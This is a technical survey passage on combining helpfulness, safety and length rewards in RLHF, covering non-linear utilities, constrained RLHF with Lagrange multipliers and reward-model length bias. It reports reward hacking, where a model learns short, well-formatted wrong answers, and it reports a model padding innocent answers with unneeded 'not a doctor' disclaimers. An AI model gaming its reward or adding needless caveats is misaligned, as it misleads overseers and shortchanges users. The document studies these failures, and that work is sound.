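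Ordinary RLHF can maximise average utility without any change to the algorithm, because its objective already averages one number per response, and that number can be u(r) instead of a weighted sum. When rewards arrive at many steps, a non-linear utility of the total, such as the Tchebycheff formula, is not the sum of the utilities at each step. *A Practical Guide* explains that this breaks the Bellman equation, the step-by-step recursion on which many reinforcement learning methods rely. The problem doesn't arise if the reward models score a reply only once, when it is complete, but it does if developers score each turn of a conversation and care about the utility of the whole.

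*Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares policies by their whole distribution of returns instead of their average returns. Under this comparison, the mixture of A and C doesn't simply dominate B, because the mixture and B have very different risks.

### Rules that rank B first

Several simple rules put B ahead of both alternatives when a developer applies them to each answer.

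| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.5625 | 0.55 | 0.544 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness if safety is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.26 | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The square root is a saturating transform, meaning that each extra point of score adds less than the one before. Every rule in the table still produces a single number for the training algorithm. The problem with B therefore comes from adding raw scores, and a developer can avoid it while keeping scalar rewards. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, for instance, multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

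The minimum rule gives credit only for improving the worst score. The threshold rule treats safety scores of 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, and if every sampled answer falls below the threshold, they all earn zero, so training can't favor the closest one. A product can also fall to zero because of one bad factor. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training models to reason, avoids this with what it calls bounded multiplication. For each of four kinds of low-value reasoning step, it multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the fraction of steps that are of that kind and λ is the largest fraction of the reward they can remove. With λ = 0.5, even a response made up entirely of one kind of bad step would keep half its reward.

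Non-linear rules also need scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry reward models don't provide. If we add 1 to every safety score in the example, the weighted sum ranks the answers as before, but the products become 0.99, 0.80 and 0.40, and the recipe comes first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that training on comparisons doesn't fix the zero point of the scores, so it can differ from prompt to prompt. A developer who multiplies two raw reward-model scores may therefore get a different rule on each prompt.

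Their remedy is to measure each score from a reference response to the same prompt. For helpfulness and safety the combined reward is

u(x, y) = log σ( r_h(x, y) − r_h^ref(x) ) + log σ( r_s(x, y) − r_s^ref(x) ).

Each σ is the probability that a judge would prefer the response to the reference on that quality. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the probability that the response is preferred on both qualities if the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response. That assumption is probably less plausible for helpfulness and verbosity, since judges may treat detail as helpful.

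For example, one response might beat the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. Their raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total. After the transformation, with a KL strength of 1, the balanced response becomes about 1.8 times as likely relative to the other. The transformation also limits the reward for improving a quality that is already strong. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies a response's relative probability by about 10 under raw scores and by about 1.01 under transformed ones.

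Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. The safety reference was a canned reply such as "I can't answer that". The helpfulness reference was the estimated 85th-percentile score among the starting model's responses to the prompt. A separate judge preferred the models trained on transformed rewards at every level of divergence from the starting model, while models trained on the raw sum usually got worse on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

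### When easy points replace hard ones

The same compensation can spoil training even when each reward correctly measures what it covers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, discusses a reward that added points for accuracy and for grounding answers in evidence, and subtracted points for cost, redundancy and actions. Each term applied whether or not the answer was correct. The account calls this "a reward that describes a good agent without requiring one", though it improved behaviour compared with a reward for correctness alone.

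Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, measured such a failure in mathematics, using equal weights for accuracy, format and length control. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3. Training lowered Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%. But a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same kind of reward.

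Yuan and colleagues blame the failure on combining the rewards into one number, which gives a correct but badly formatted answer the same score as a well-formatted wrong one. That is true at equal weights, but a different weighting would separate them. Format and length can contribute at most 2 points together, so any weight above 2 on accuracy ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. A fixed sum can impose a strict priority whenever the top priority is pass-or-fail and the other rewards have a ceiling. It can't do so for a graded safety score, because a gain in another reward can always outweigh a small enough loss of safety. Even the equal-weight sum gave its highest score to correct, well-formatted answers, so part of the failure came from training, in which the model learned the easier rewards first.

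### The Inada-inspired transformation

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in linear aggregation. It is insensitive to critically low scores, because several mildly good scores can offset a terrible one. It also rewards gains on a quality that is already satisfactory as much as gains on one that is unacceptably poor.

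Their fix borrows from the Inada conditions in economics, which describe a person who values the first slices of bread enormously and the thousandth hardly at all. It sets a threshold τ for an acceptable score and treats the two sides differently:

- above τ, the transformed score is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1;
- at or below τ, it is k(r − τ).

The parameter γ controls how quickly the curve flattens, and k controls how steeply it penalises low scores. The main experiment used γ = 1, k = 2 and τ = 0, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. With these settings, a harmlessness score of 3 counts as 1.39, and a score of −3 counts as −6.

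This transformation is milder than the economics behind it. Under the Inada conditions, the value of an extra unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so nothing can make up for starvation. The transformation is linear below the threshold, so extra helpfulness can still offset harm at a fixed rate. In the earlier example, the recipe scoring 9 and −3 has a transformed total of 3, and the warning scoring 4 and 1 has a total of about 4.7. But raising the recipe's helpfulness score to 13 brings its total to 7, which is higher than the warning's.

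Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the transformation on prompts from a public helpfulness dataset. A larger Gemma model compared its answers with those of a baseline trained on the plain, equal-weight sum. On harmlessness, the model trained with the transformation won about 34% of comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%, so it won 75% of those that had a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of those that had a winner. The researchers then switched off one part of the transformation at a time. The preference rates below count a tie as half a win.

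| Harmlessness transformation | Preferred on harmlessness | Preferred on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full version (k = 2, γ = 1) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| No extra penalty for low scores (k = 1, γ = 1) | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| No flattening of high scores (k = 2, γ = 0) | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Most of the benefit seems to come from the steeper penalty. Without the flattening, the model is a little less harmless and rather more helpful. Without the steeper penalty, helpfulness collapses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace this collapse to evasive answers, but it is hard to see why a lighter penalty for harm should make a model more evasive.

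Run-to-run variation may explain part of the pattern. With γ = 0 and k = 1, the transformation only subtracts τ from every reward, which can't change the ideal policy. Yet on validation prompts, models trained this way with τ at −10, −1 and 5 won 68%, 48% and 68% of decided harmlessness comparisons against the baseline. The standard errors of about 0.01 don't capture this variation, because they reflect the choice of test prompts and not the effect of retraining the model. The full version won 77% on the same prompts, which is above this range, but it was selected from 24 settings. The experiment also didn't test the obvious linear alternative, a sum with twice the weight on harmlessness. So it is decent evidence that an equal-weight sum was a poor choice for this model, but weak evidence that no weighted sum would have done as well.

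### A safety score on a mathematics prompt

When the answers to a prompt have nearly equal safety scores, helpfulness determines their ranking. If every answer to the odd-numbers question has exactly the same safety score c(x), the safety term multiplies each answer's probability by the same factor, exp(w_s c(x) / β). The probabilities must add up to 1, so the factor cancels. The safety weight could be 2 or 200 without changing the policy on that prompt. GRPO instead removes the constant by subtracting the group's average reward.

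Random error in the safety model keeps the safety scores of two harmless answers from cancelling exactly. Suppose a correct answer to a mathematics prompt leads a wrong one by 1 point of helpfulness, both are harmless, and the error in the gap between their safety scores has a standard deviation of 0.25. With a safety weight of 2, the wrong answer gets the higher total about 2% of the time. If the developer raises the weight to 8 to suppress gas recipes, that rises to about 31%. A heavy fixed weight on safety can therefore make wrong answers outscore correct ones more often, even when the safety model is right on average.

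Bias does more damage because it pushes every update the same way. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that their baseline model had learned to raise its harmlessness score on innocent questions. When asked about hot dog toppings, it offered pleasantries and then said it was an AI language model and not a doctor. Its answer about a surge protector ended with a similar disclaimer. The harmlessness score evidently varied between responses to those prompts. A smaller weight on harmlessness there would have helped, as would a reward model that gave no credit for the disclaimer.

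A fixed weight can go wrong in a third way, even with a noiseless and unbiased Bradley-Terry model. The gap between two scores reflects how much judges agree, not how much is at stake. Judges might agree 95% of the time that a wedding speech is safer without a crude joke, and 95% of the time that a warning is safer than a recipe for toxic gas. Both gaps are about 3 points, so a fixed weight penalizes the joke as much as the recipe. If safety scores measured expected harm in a common unit, a fixed weight would be much easier to defend.

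### Length can be good or bad

Verbosity rarely cancels this way. For example, the odd-numbers question can end with "just the number" or "show me why". The model can reply with only the number, in 5 tokens, or add an explanation, for a total of 205.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores only whether the number is correct, so that both replies get the same score. The verbosity term, which differs by 200 w_v between them, then decides which reply wins. The long reply wins on both prompts if w_v is positive, and the short one wins on both if it is negative. Choosing correctly on both prompts would require a positive weight on one and a negative weight on the other, which is impossible with a fixed w_v.

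A real helpfulness model would see some difference between the replies. Let g be the helpfulness score of the long reply minus that of the short one. The sum ranks both prompts correctly if

g("just the number") < −200 w_v < g("show me why").

If the helpfulness model gives the explanation a premium of 0.5 when the user doesn't want it and 1.5 when the user does, then w_v = −0.005 works. The penalty takes 1 point off the long reply on both prompts, so the long reply loses by half a point when the explanation is unwanted and wins by half a point when it is wanted. A constant length penalty can therefore be right, provided the helpfulness model already scores detail higher where users want it and its only error is to overrate detail everywhere. Measurements of length bias in reward models show how far this condition holds.

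The size of the verbosity weight causes problems, as well as its sign. At −0.005 per token, a proof that needs 1,000 more tokens than a sketch gets 5 points less from the verbosity term. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result for a fixed cap on length. Compared with ordinary training, a cap of about 4,000 tokens lowered the score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 41.0 to 32.5. On MATH-500, a generally easier set, it lowered the score only from 87.2 to 86.5.

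Their own method divides each response's length ℓ by the average ℓ̄ of the group of responses to the same prompt, and multiplies the reward instead of adding to it:

R(x, y) / (1 + α ℓ / ℓ̄).

The multiplication matters when all the answers in a group are about equally good. An additive penalty still favours the shortest, by the same amount whether the answers are all excellent or all useless. In the product, the effect of length is proportional to R, so a worthless answer, with R = 0, gains nothing from being short. When Li and colleagues tried additive penalties of several strengths, the model rapidly shortened its responses and its task reward fell. The product works as intended only if zero reward means a worthless answer. In the chat experiments, they set the zero by comparing each response with a reference response and mapping the difference to the range from 0 to 1.

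With this reward, Qwen3-8B improved from 77.2 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, while its average response stayed at about 1,180 tokens. The same training without a length term reached 90.6 and doubled the length to 2,343 tokens. The chat results don't include a run with an additive penalty, so they don't show that a well-chosen sum would have done worse. Dividing by the group average solves only the problem of scale, because the length factor still favours the shorter of two replies on every prompt. R has to account for whether the user wanted an explanation.

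### Moving the context into the score

A defender of fixed weights can reply that the number of tokens was a bad score to begin with. Nobody wants length as such, or brevity as such. Let ℓ*(x) be a suitable length for prompt x, and replace the token count with

r_v(x, y) = −| ln( ℓ / ℓ*(x) ) |,

which is 0 at the suitable length and falls as the response gets too long or too short. With a target of 5 tokens for "just the number" and 200 for "show me why", any positive constant weight now favours the right reply on each prompt. The weights are as fixed as before, and the context has moved into the score.

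This reply is correct, and it generalises. A safety weight that depends on the prompt, w_s(x), gives the same total as a constant weight of 1 on the score w_s(x) r_s(x, y). In the extreme case, a developer could build one reward model that scores exactly what people want and give it a weight of 1. Whether fixed weights are too rigid therefore depends on which scores are being summed. In practice, a developer chooses between learning weights that vary with the prompt and learning scores that already take the prompt into account.

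For verbosity, improving the score has an advantage over improving the weight. A prompt-dependent weight on the token count can reward longer answers to "show me why", but it rewards an extra token as much at 2,000 tokens as at 200, so only the helpfulness score can stop the growth. A score based on a target length peaks at that length. The target depends only on the prompt, so the policy can't raise it by writing more. But someone still has to estimate a suitable length for every kind of request, and 200 tokens of padding score as well on length as 200 tokens of explanation.

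## Theory: setting limits instead of weights

It is often easier to say how much harm is too much than how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth. In constrained RLHF, the developer sets a limit on harm and an algorithm works out the weight. This avoids the rigidity of fixed weights if the limit applies to each prompt separately, but a limit on average harm leads to the same policy as a fixed linear mixture with the right weight.

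### From a limit to a weight

Let c(x, y) be a harm score, higher for worse responses, and let τ be the most average harm the developer will accept. The problem is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ τ.

The standard approach is to put a price on harm. This turns the problem into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[ r(x, y) − λ c(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ) + λτ.

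The price λ, which is never negative, is called the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the last term is a constant and the rest is the ordinary RLHF objective with r − λc as the reward. The ideal policy is therefore

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( (r(x, y) − λ c(x, y)) / β ).

Suppose a model can either comply with a request, which has a reward of 1 and a harm of 1, or decline, which has a reward and harm of 0. The reference model does each half the time, β is 0.5 and the harm limit is 0.3, so the model may comply at most 30% of the time. The ideal policy complies with probability σ((1 − λ)/0.5), which is 88% at λ = 0 and 50% at λ = 1. This probability falls to 30% when (1 − λ)/0.5 = ln(0.3/0.7), or λ ≈ 1.42.

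If π_λ has average harm of exactly τ, no other policy within the limit achieves a higher objective. Let π be any policy with average harm of at most τ. Its objective is at most L(π, λ), because the Lagrangian only adds λ times the unused part of the limit. L(π, λ) is at most L(π_λ, λ), because π_λ maximises the Lagrangian at that λ. L(π_λ, λ) equals the objective for π_λ, because π_λ uses the whole limit.

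The argument holds only if a suitable λ exists. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, assume that some policy keeps average harm strictly below the limit. Because the objective is concave in the policy's probabilities and average harm is linear in them, this assumption guarantees strong duality, meaning that for some λ, the best value of the Lagrangian equals the best value of the constrained problem. If training on helpfulness alone keeps harm within the limit, that λ is 0.

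Conversely, whatever weight a developer puts on harm, the resulting policy is the best among those that do no more harm on average. So limits on average harm and fixed weights can produce exactly the same policies.

A fixed weight and a fixed limit respond differently when the reward scores change. If a new helpfulness model gives scores twice as large, complying earns 2 instead of 1, and a fixed λ of 1.42 lets compliance rise from 30% to 76%. A developer who had set a limit would recalculate λ as 2.42, and compliance would stay at 30%. But adding a constant to every harm score makes a limit stricter or looser, while the policy that maximizes a weighted sum stays the same. Bradley-Terry models leave that constant undetermined. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the policy to exceed the reference model's average safety score by a chosen margin. Any constant then cancels,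 even one that differs from prompt to prompt.

### Without the KL penalty

If β is 0, the model always complies when λ is below 1 and never complies when λ is above 1, a jump like the one in the earlier two-response example. When λ is exactly 1, all compliance rates tie, so the best policy within the limit, which complies 30% of the time, scores the same as policies that break the limit and policies that are needlessly cautious.

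A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), describes a similar case. An agent starts on the left in, say, three quarters of episodes and on the right in the rest. Being on the right earns 1 on both rewards. Moving there from the left earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, while staying on the left earns nothing. The second reward must average at least 0. Always moving breaks this limit, with an average of −0.5. Never moving meets the limit but averages only 0.25 on the first reward. Moving a third of the time raises that to 0.5 and meets the limit exactly. When the multiplier on the second reward is set correctly, moving and staying give the same total, so an optimiser that maximises only the total may return always moving or never moving, which are both worse than the mix.

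Some papers state the problem more strongly. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a constrained problem in which no linear combination of the rewards induces the optimal policy. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) includes constrained problems among those that no fixed reward function can formulate. Both results are consistent with the equivalence for RLHF, because the KL penalty on a response depends on how often the policy produces it and so isn't a fixed reward. As explained earlier, this dependence breaks the ties and leaves one best policy for each λ.

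### Calculating the multiplier before training

For each λ, the highest value of the Lagrangian has a formula, known as the dual function:

D(λ) = β E_x[ ln E_ref[ exp( (r − λc) / β ) ] ] + λτ,

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses to prompt x. The right multiplier minimises D. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give its slope, which is τ minus the average harm of π_λ. The slope never falls as λ rises, so average harm never rises, and a simple search can find the λ at which harm equals the limit: try a value, see whether harm is too high or too low, and halve the range.

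This search doesn't require training a model for each λ. We can estimate the average harm of π_λ by sampling responses from the reference model and weighting each one by exp((r − λc)/β). In the example, at λ = 1.42, a compliant response gets a weight of 0.43 and a refusal gets 1, so π_λ complies 0.43/1.43, or 30%, of the time.

Huang and colleagues call their version one-shot because it calculates λ first, then trains the language model once with λ fixed. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca and scored them with public reward and safety models. They then calculated λ for eight safety margins, from −1.4 to 5.4 points, and trained models with those values. The measured improvements in safety were close to the predictions, and the models nearly met their limits. Since the same safety model supplied the training scores and the measurements,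 this is good evidence that the calculation works but weaker evidence about actual harm. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a separate judge, also generally found that models trained with a larger λ were safer and less helpful.

Estimating λ accurately requires many responses per prompt. The estimate settled with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too large with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits. This is probably because a strict limit relies on safe responses that the reference model seldom produces, so a small sample contains few of them.

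The theoretical guarantees are less reassuring than the experiment. Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the reward and safety models cause only small errors in the result. But Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that the proof assumes the true optimum also meets the limit when scored by the imperfect safety model, which is hard to verify. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using a finite sample, but it grows exponentially as β shrinks. For the comply/decline example, with λ searched between 0 and 2, it would take more than 10²² responses per prompt to bring the part of the bound that depends on that number below 0.1. In practice, the estimate is far more accurate than the bound guarantees.

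Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and use the multiplier λ to choose among several sampled responses, returning the one with the highest r − λc. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, they calculated a λ of 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When GPT-4o mini rated the responses, its harmlessness ratings barely changed between λ = 0 and λ = 2. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o mini, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models. That explanation is plausible, but the reduction in harm still lacks independent confirmation.

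### One limit for all prompts, or one for each

Suppose the example also has a second, equally common prompt. Complying with it earns a reward of 3 and, as with the first prompt, does 1 unit of harm. The table gives the ideal policy under four ways of setting the multiplier.

| Multiplier | Compliance, first prompt | Compliance, second prompt | Average harm | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
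| 1.42 on both, from the first prompt alone | 30% | 96% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 2.85 on both | 2.4% | 57.6% | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 3.42 on both | 0.8% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1.42 on the first, 3.42 on the second | 30% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The multiplier calculated from the first prompt alone allows more than twice the permitted harm once the second prompt appears. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their calculation is sensitive to such mismatches between calibration and deployment prompts. As a precaution, they suggest repeating it on resampled sets of prompts and using one of the higher multipliers.

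A multiplier of 2.85 meets the average limit, and nearly all the harm it allows is on the second prompt, where each unit of harm adds three times as much reward. This is the correct solution if the limit is on the average, but it means the model complies with a harmful request more often because complying is more helpful. Few developers would want that if the second prompt asks for a recipe for poisonous gas.

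To hold each prompt to 30%, the developer can write a separate limit for each one:

E[ c(x, y) given x ] ≤ τ for every prompt x.

The Lagrangian then has a multiplier λ(x) for every prompt, and the ideal policy uses r − λ(x)c as its reward. In the example, the multipliers are 1.42 and 3.42. A fixed mixture can keep both prompts within the limit only by using the larger multiplier on both. That nearly eliminates compliance on the first prompt, where the limit allows 30%, and lowers the average reward from 0.60 to 0.45.

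This is the clearest case in theory for weights that depend on the prompt, and it gives a precise meaning to the complaint by Wang, Xiong and colleagues that fixed coefficients are too rigid. It also suggests that such weights should depend on how strongly the helpfulness reward favors complying, which is why the second prompt needs a larger multiplier. A weight based on how dangerous a prompt is would be the same for both prompts, since they carry the same harm. Where the helpfulness reward alone would keep harm within the limit, as on the odd-numbers question, λ(x) is 0.

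With a limit on average length, the multiplier is the penalty for each token. A single multiplier for all prompts is easier to justify here, at least for controlling a computing bill, which depends only on the total number of tokens.

### A limit on every response

Even when each prompt has its own limit, 30% of the people who send that prompt can receive the harmful answer. Chittepu and colleagues note that controlling average harm can miss rare but severe failures. For example, one response in a thousand with a harm of 100 adds only 0.1 to the average.

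Like a weighted sum, an average limit can also favor a mixture of extreme responses over a compromise. In the household-cleaners example, a mixture of full recipes and refusals meets an average safety limit of 0.6 and is slightly more helpful on average than the warning. With little or no KL penalty, the constrained optimum is mostly that mixture.

A stricter rule would require c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the model might give. Du and colleagues describe this as hard to solve with neural networks because it restricts every possible response. Like most earlier work, they limit the average of c instead. Rectified policy optimisation, a later training method, penalises violations prompt by prompt.

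No finite weight can enforce the strict rule perfectly, because the ideal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. A large fixed weight can come close if the harm score is pass-or-fail. In the two-prompt example, a λ of 6.45 keeps compliance to 0.1% or less on both prompts. This weight is higher than the first prompt needs, but that does no damage because the rule forbids complying there. A fixed mixture therefore handles an outright ban better than it handles moderate limits on prompts with very different rewards. With a graded harm score, however, a very large weight pushes the model towards the least harmful response, often a refusal, even when a more helpful one would also be acceptable.

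### Adjusting the multiplier during training

One-shot methods calculate λ for the ideal policy, which a real network may not reach. The main alternative is a primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier λ together. Safe RLHF, the best-known constrained method for language models, works this way. After each policy update, it measures average harm, then raises λ if harm is above the limit or lowers it, to a minimum of 0, if harm is below the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats constrained training as the problem of finding a policy that does well under the worst multiplier in a given set.

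These updates can go round in circles because each reacts late to the other. While harm is above the limit, λ keeps rising. By the time harm has fallen to the limit, λ is too high, so the policy becomes too cautious. Then λ drifts down until harm is above the limit again. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a bilinear problem. In its simplest form, one player raises the product xy by changing x, and the other lowers it by changing y. With step size α, the updates are

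x_new = x + αy and y_new = y − αx.

The solution is at (0, 0), but x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + α² at every step, so (x, y) spirals away from it. Suitable averages of x and y over the steps can still converge to the solution, but this is little help to a developer who deploys the last version of the model.

The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference, which dampens the cycles, but not always enough to stop them. Li and colleagues tested this on a problem almost identical to the comply/decline example, except that the reference model already complies 30% of the time and β is only 0.05. The optimum is the reference policy itself, with λ = 1. Standard updates with a step size of 0.6 kept oscillating because β was too small. When the policy and the multiplier are each updated using the other's previous value, small deviations from the optimum die out only if β is larger than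 the multiplier's step size times the variance of harm, which here is 0.6 × 0.21, or about 0.13. At β = 0.5 the cycles would die out. They would also shrink, slowly, if the multiplier were updated using the new policy instead of the previous one, so the example doesn't show that every simple method fails.

Their remedy, optimistic updating, anticipates the next step. In the version they used for language models, the multiplier responds to twice the current violation minus the previous one. If harm falls from 0.5 to 0.4 with a limit of 0.3, the violations are 0.2 and then 0.1, so the multiplier responds to 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0. It stops rising before harm reaches the limit because harm is already falling.

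Li and colleagues prove that with optimistic updates and suitable step sizes, the latest policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, and that a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within all the limits, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes that each update finds the best distribution over responses exactly.

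The last assumption fails for a neural network. Training changes the network's parameters instead of the probabilities themselves, the objective is no longer concave in those parameters, and each step relies on noisy estimates. The researchers prove a weaker result here, that the policy approaches a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the errors and on the minimum probability. The proof requires every update to be close to the exact step, which nobody can guarantee for a large model. The minimum probability is also extremely small for whole responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some 100-token response must have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less. Separately, a network with limited capacity may be unable to mix its behaviours freely, and then it may have no multiplier that meets the limit exactly.

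Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with both the standard and optimistic methods. The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the standard version ended with worse safety scores. They had chosen large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, so the experiment shows that the optimistic method helps when training is prone to oscillate, but not how much it helps at the smaller step sizes a cautious developer would use.

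## Measurements of reward models: length as a stand-in for quality

Weighted sums and limits both take the reward scores as given. As the odd-numbers example showed, a constant length penalty can be right if the helpfulness model's only error is to overrate detail by the same amount on every prompt. Since 2023, researchers measuring how real reward models score length have found that the error differs widely between models, and probably between kinds of prompt too. Some recent models underrate long answers instead.

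### How much of the gain came from length

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots the scores that a reward model, trained on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, gave to 4,000 responses. Longer responses tended to score higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) estimated how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length alone.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains questions that need long answers, with human judgements of those answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse reply, following different instructions for each. To estimate how much the reward would have risen if lengths had stayed the same, the researchers sorted responses into buckets 20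 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after training within each bucket.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
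| Win rate against starting model, longest of 8 samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The shares for WebGPT and Stack are rough because few responses after training were as short as those before it. With a stronger KL penalty, the shares were 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's share may be high partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length.

The length-only reward in the table is 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|, where ℓ is the response's length and L is a target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. It resembles the target-length score from the earlier discussion of verbosity, but uses one target for a whole dataset. Although it ignores content, it did about as well as the learned reward models. The win rates come from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, and a preference for long answers in those models may explain part of this result, but not all of it. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest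 of eight responses from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-only reward did, and those longest-of-eight answers won only about half the time.

Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler is improbable under the reference model, so a policy that has to write more while staying close to that model may add description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it barely changed on Stack. The reward models contributed little beyond what counting tokens could provide. But the extra length apparently brought something the annotators liked, which is evidence against treating length as pure noise.

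### When a correlation is a bias

If longer answers are often better, an accurate reward model will give them higher scores. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work that split a response's win rate into two parts. One part depends on how much information the response contains, which usually grows with length, and the other doesn't depend on length. Longer responses won mainly because they contained more information. So the plot of 4,000 responses, taken alone, could come from a reward model with no length bias.

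A better comparison is with the labels the reward model was trained on. People preferred the longer response in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, upvotes favored it in 59.6% of Stack pairs, and the synthetic procedure favored it in 63.1% of RLCD pairs. These are mild preferences for length, yet among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues also found that in most of the reward models' confident mistakes, the shorter response was preferred but the model scored the longer one much higher. They suggest that a small set of easy examples, in which the longer response wins, has a disproportionate influence on training.

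To separate length from correctness, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, prepared three answers to each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

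All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested failed this test, in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. The researchers link this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses.

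One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gives scores that correlate positively with length (0.267) across the varied responses in RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. That figure can mislead, because a developer who saw only it might add a length penalty, which would worsen the error on mathematics.

Developers also use prompted language models as judges, and studies of these judges' verbosity bias have reached different results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and found no verbosity bias above 0.011 on its scale. It warns against generalising from a single grading rubric and one way of measuring length differences. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favoured longer responses. Some did so regardless of content, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised filler but still rewarded responses that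 were longer because they were complete. A judge that strongly penalises filler and strongly rewards useful detail can therefore look close to neutral when the two effects are averaged.

### One weight, two jobs

Because helpfulness scores may already contain a length component, the weight on a separate verbosity reward is hard to interpret. Suppose the helpfulness score is

r_h = q + 0.6L,

where q is the quality the developer cares about and L is the length in hundreds of tokens. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and −0.6 on L, the total is q + 0.6L − 0.6L = q. The negative weight looks like a preference for short answers, but all it does is cancel an error in the helpfulness model.

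Another developer might have a helpfulness model with no length component and use the same weight of −0.6, because readers have complained about long answers. The total is then q − 0.6L, which does express a preference for brevity. More generally, if the helpfulness model adds b points per hundred tokens and the developer wants a net effect of p, the right verbosity weight is

w_v = p − w_h b.

The weight w_v depends on two unknowns, the bias b and the preference p, so nobody can recover the preference from the weight without measuring the bias. The formula also links w_v to the weight on helpfulness. If the first developer doubles the helpfulness weight and leaves w_v alone, the total becomes 2q + 0.6L, so trying to get more helpful answers also rewards padding.

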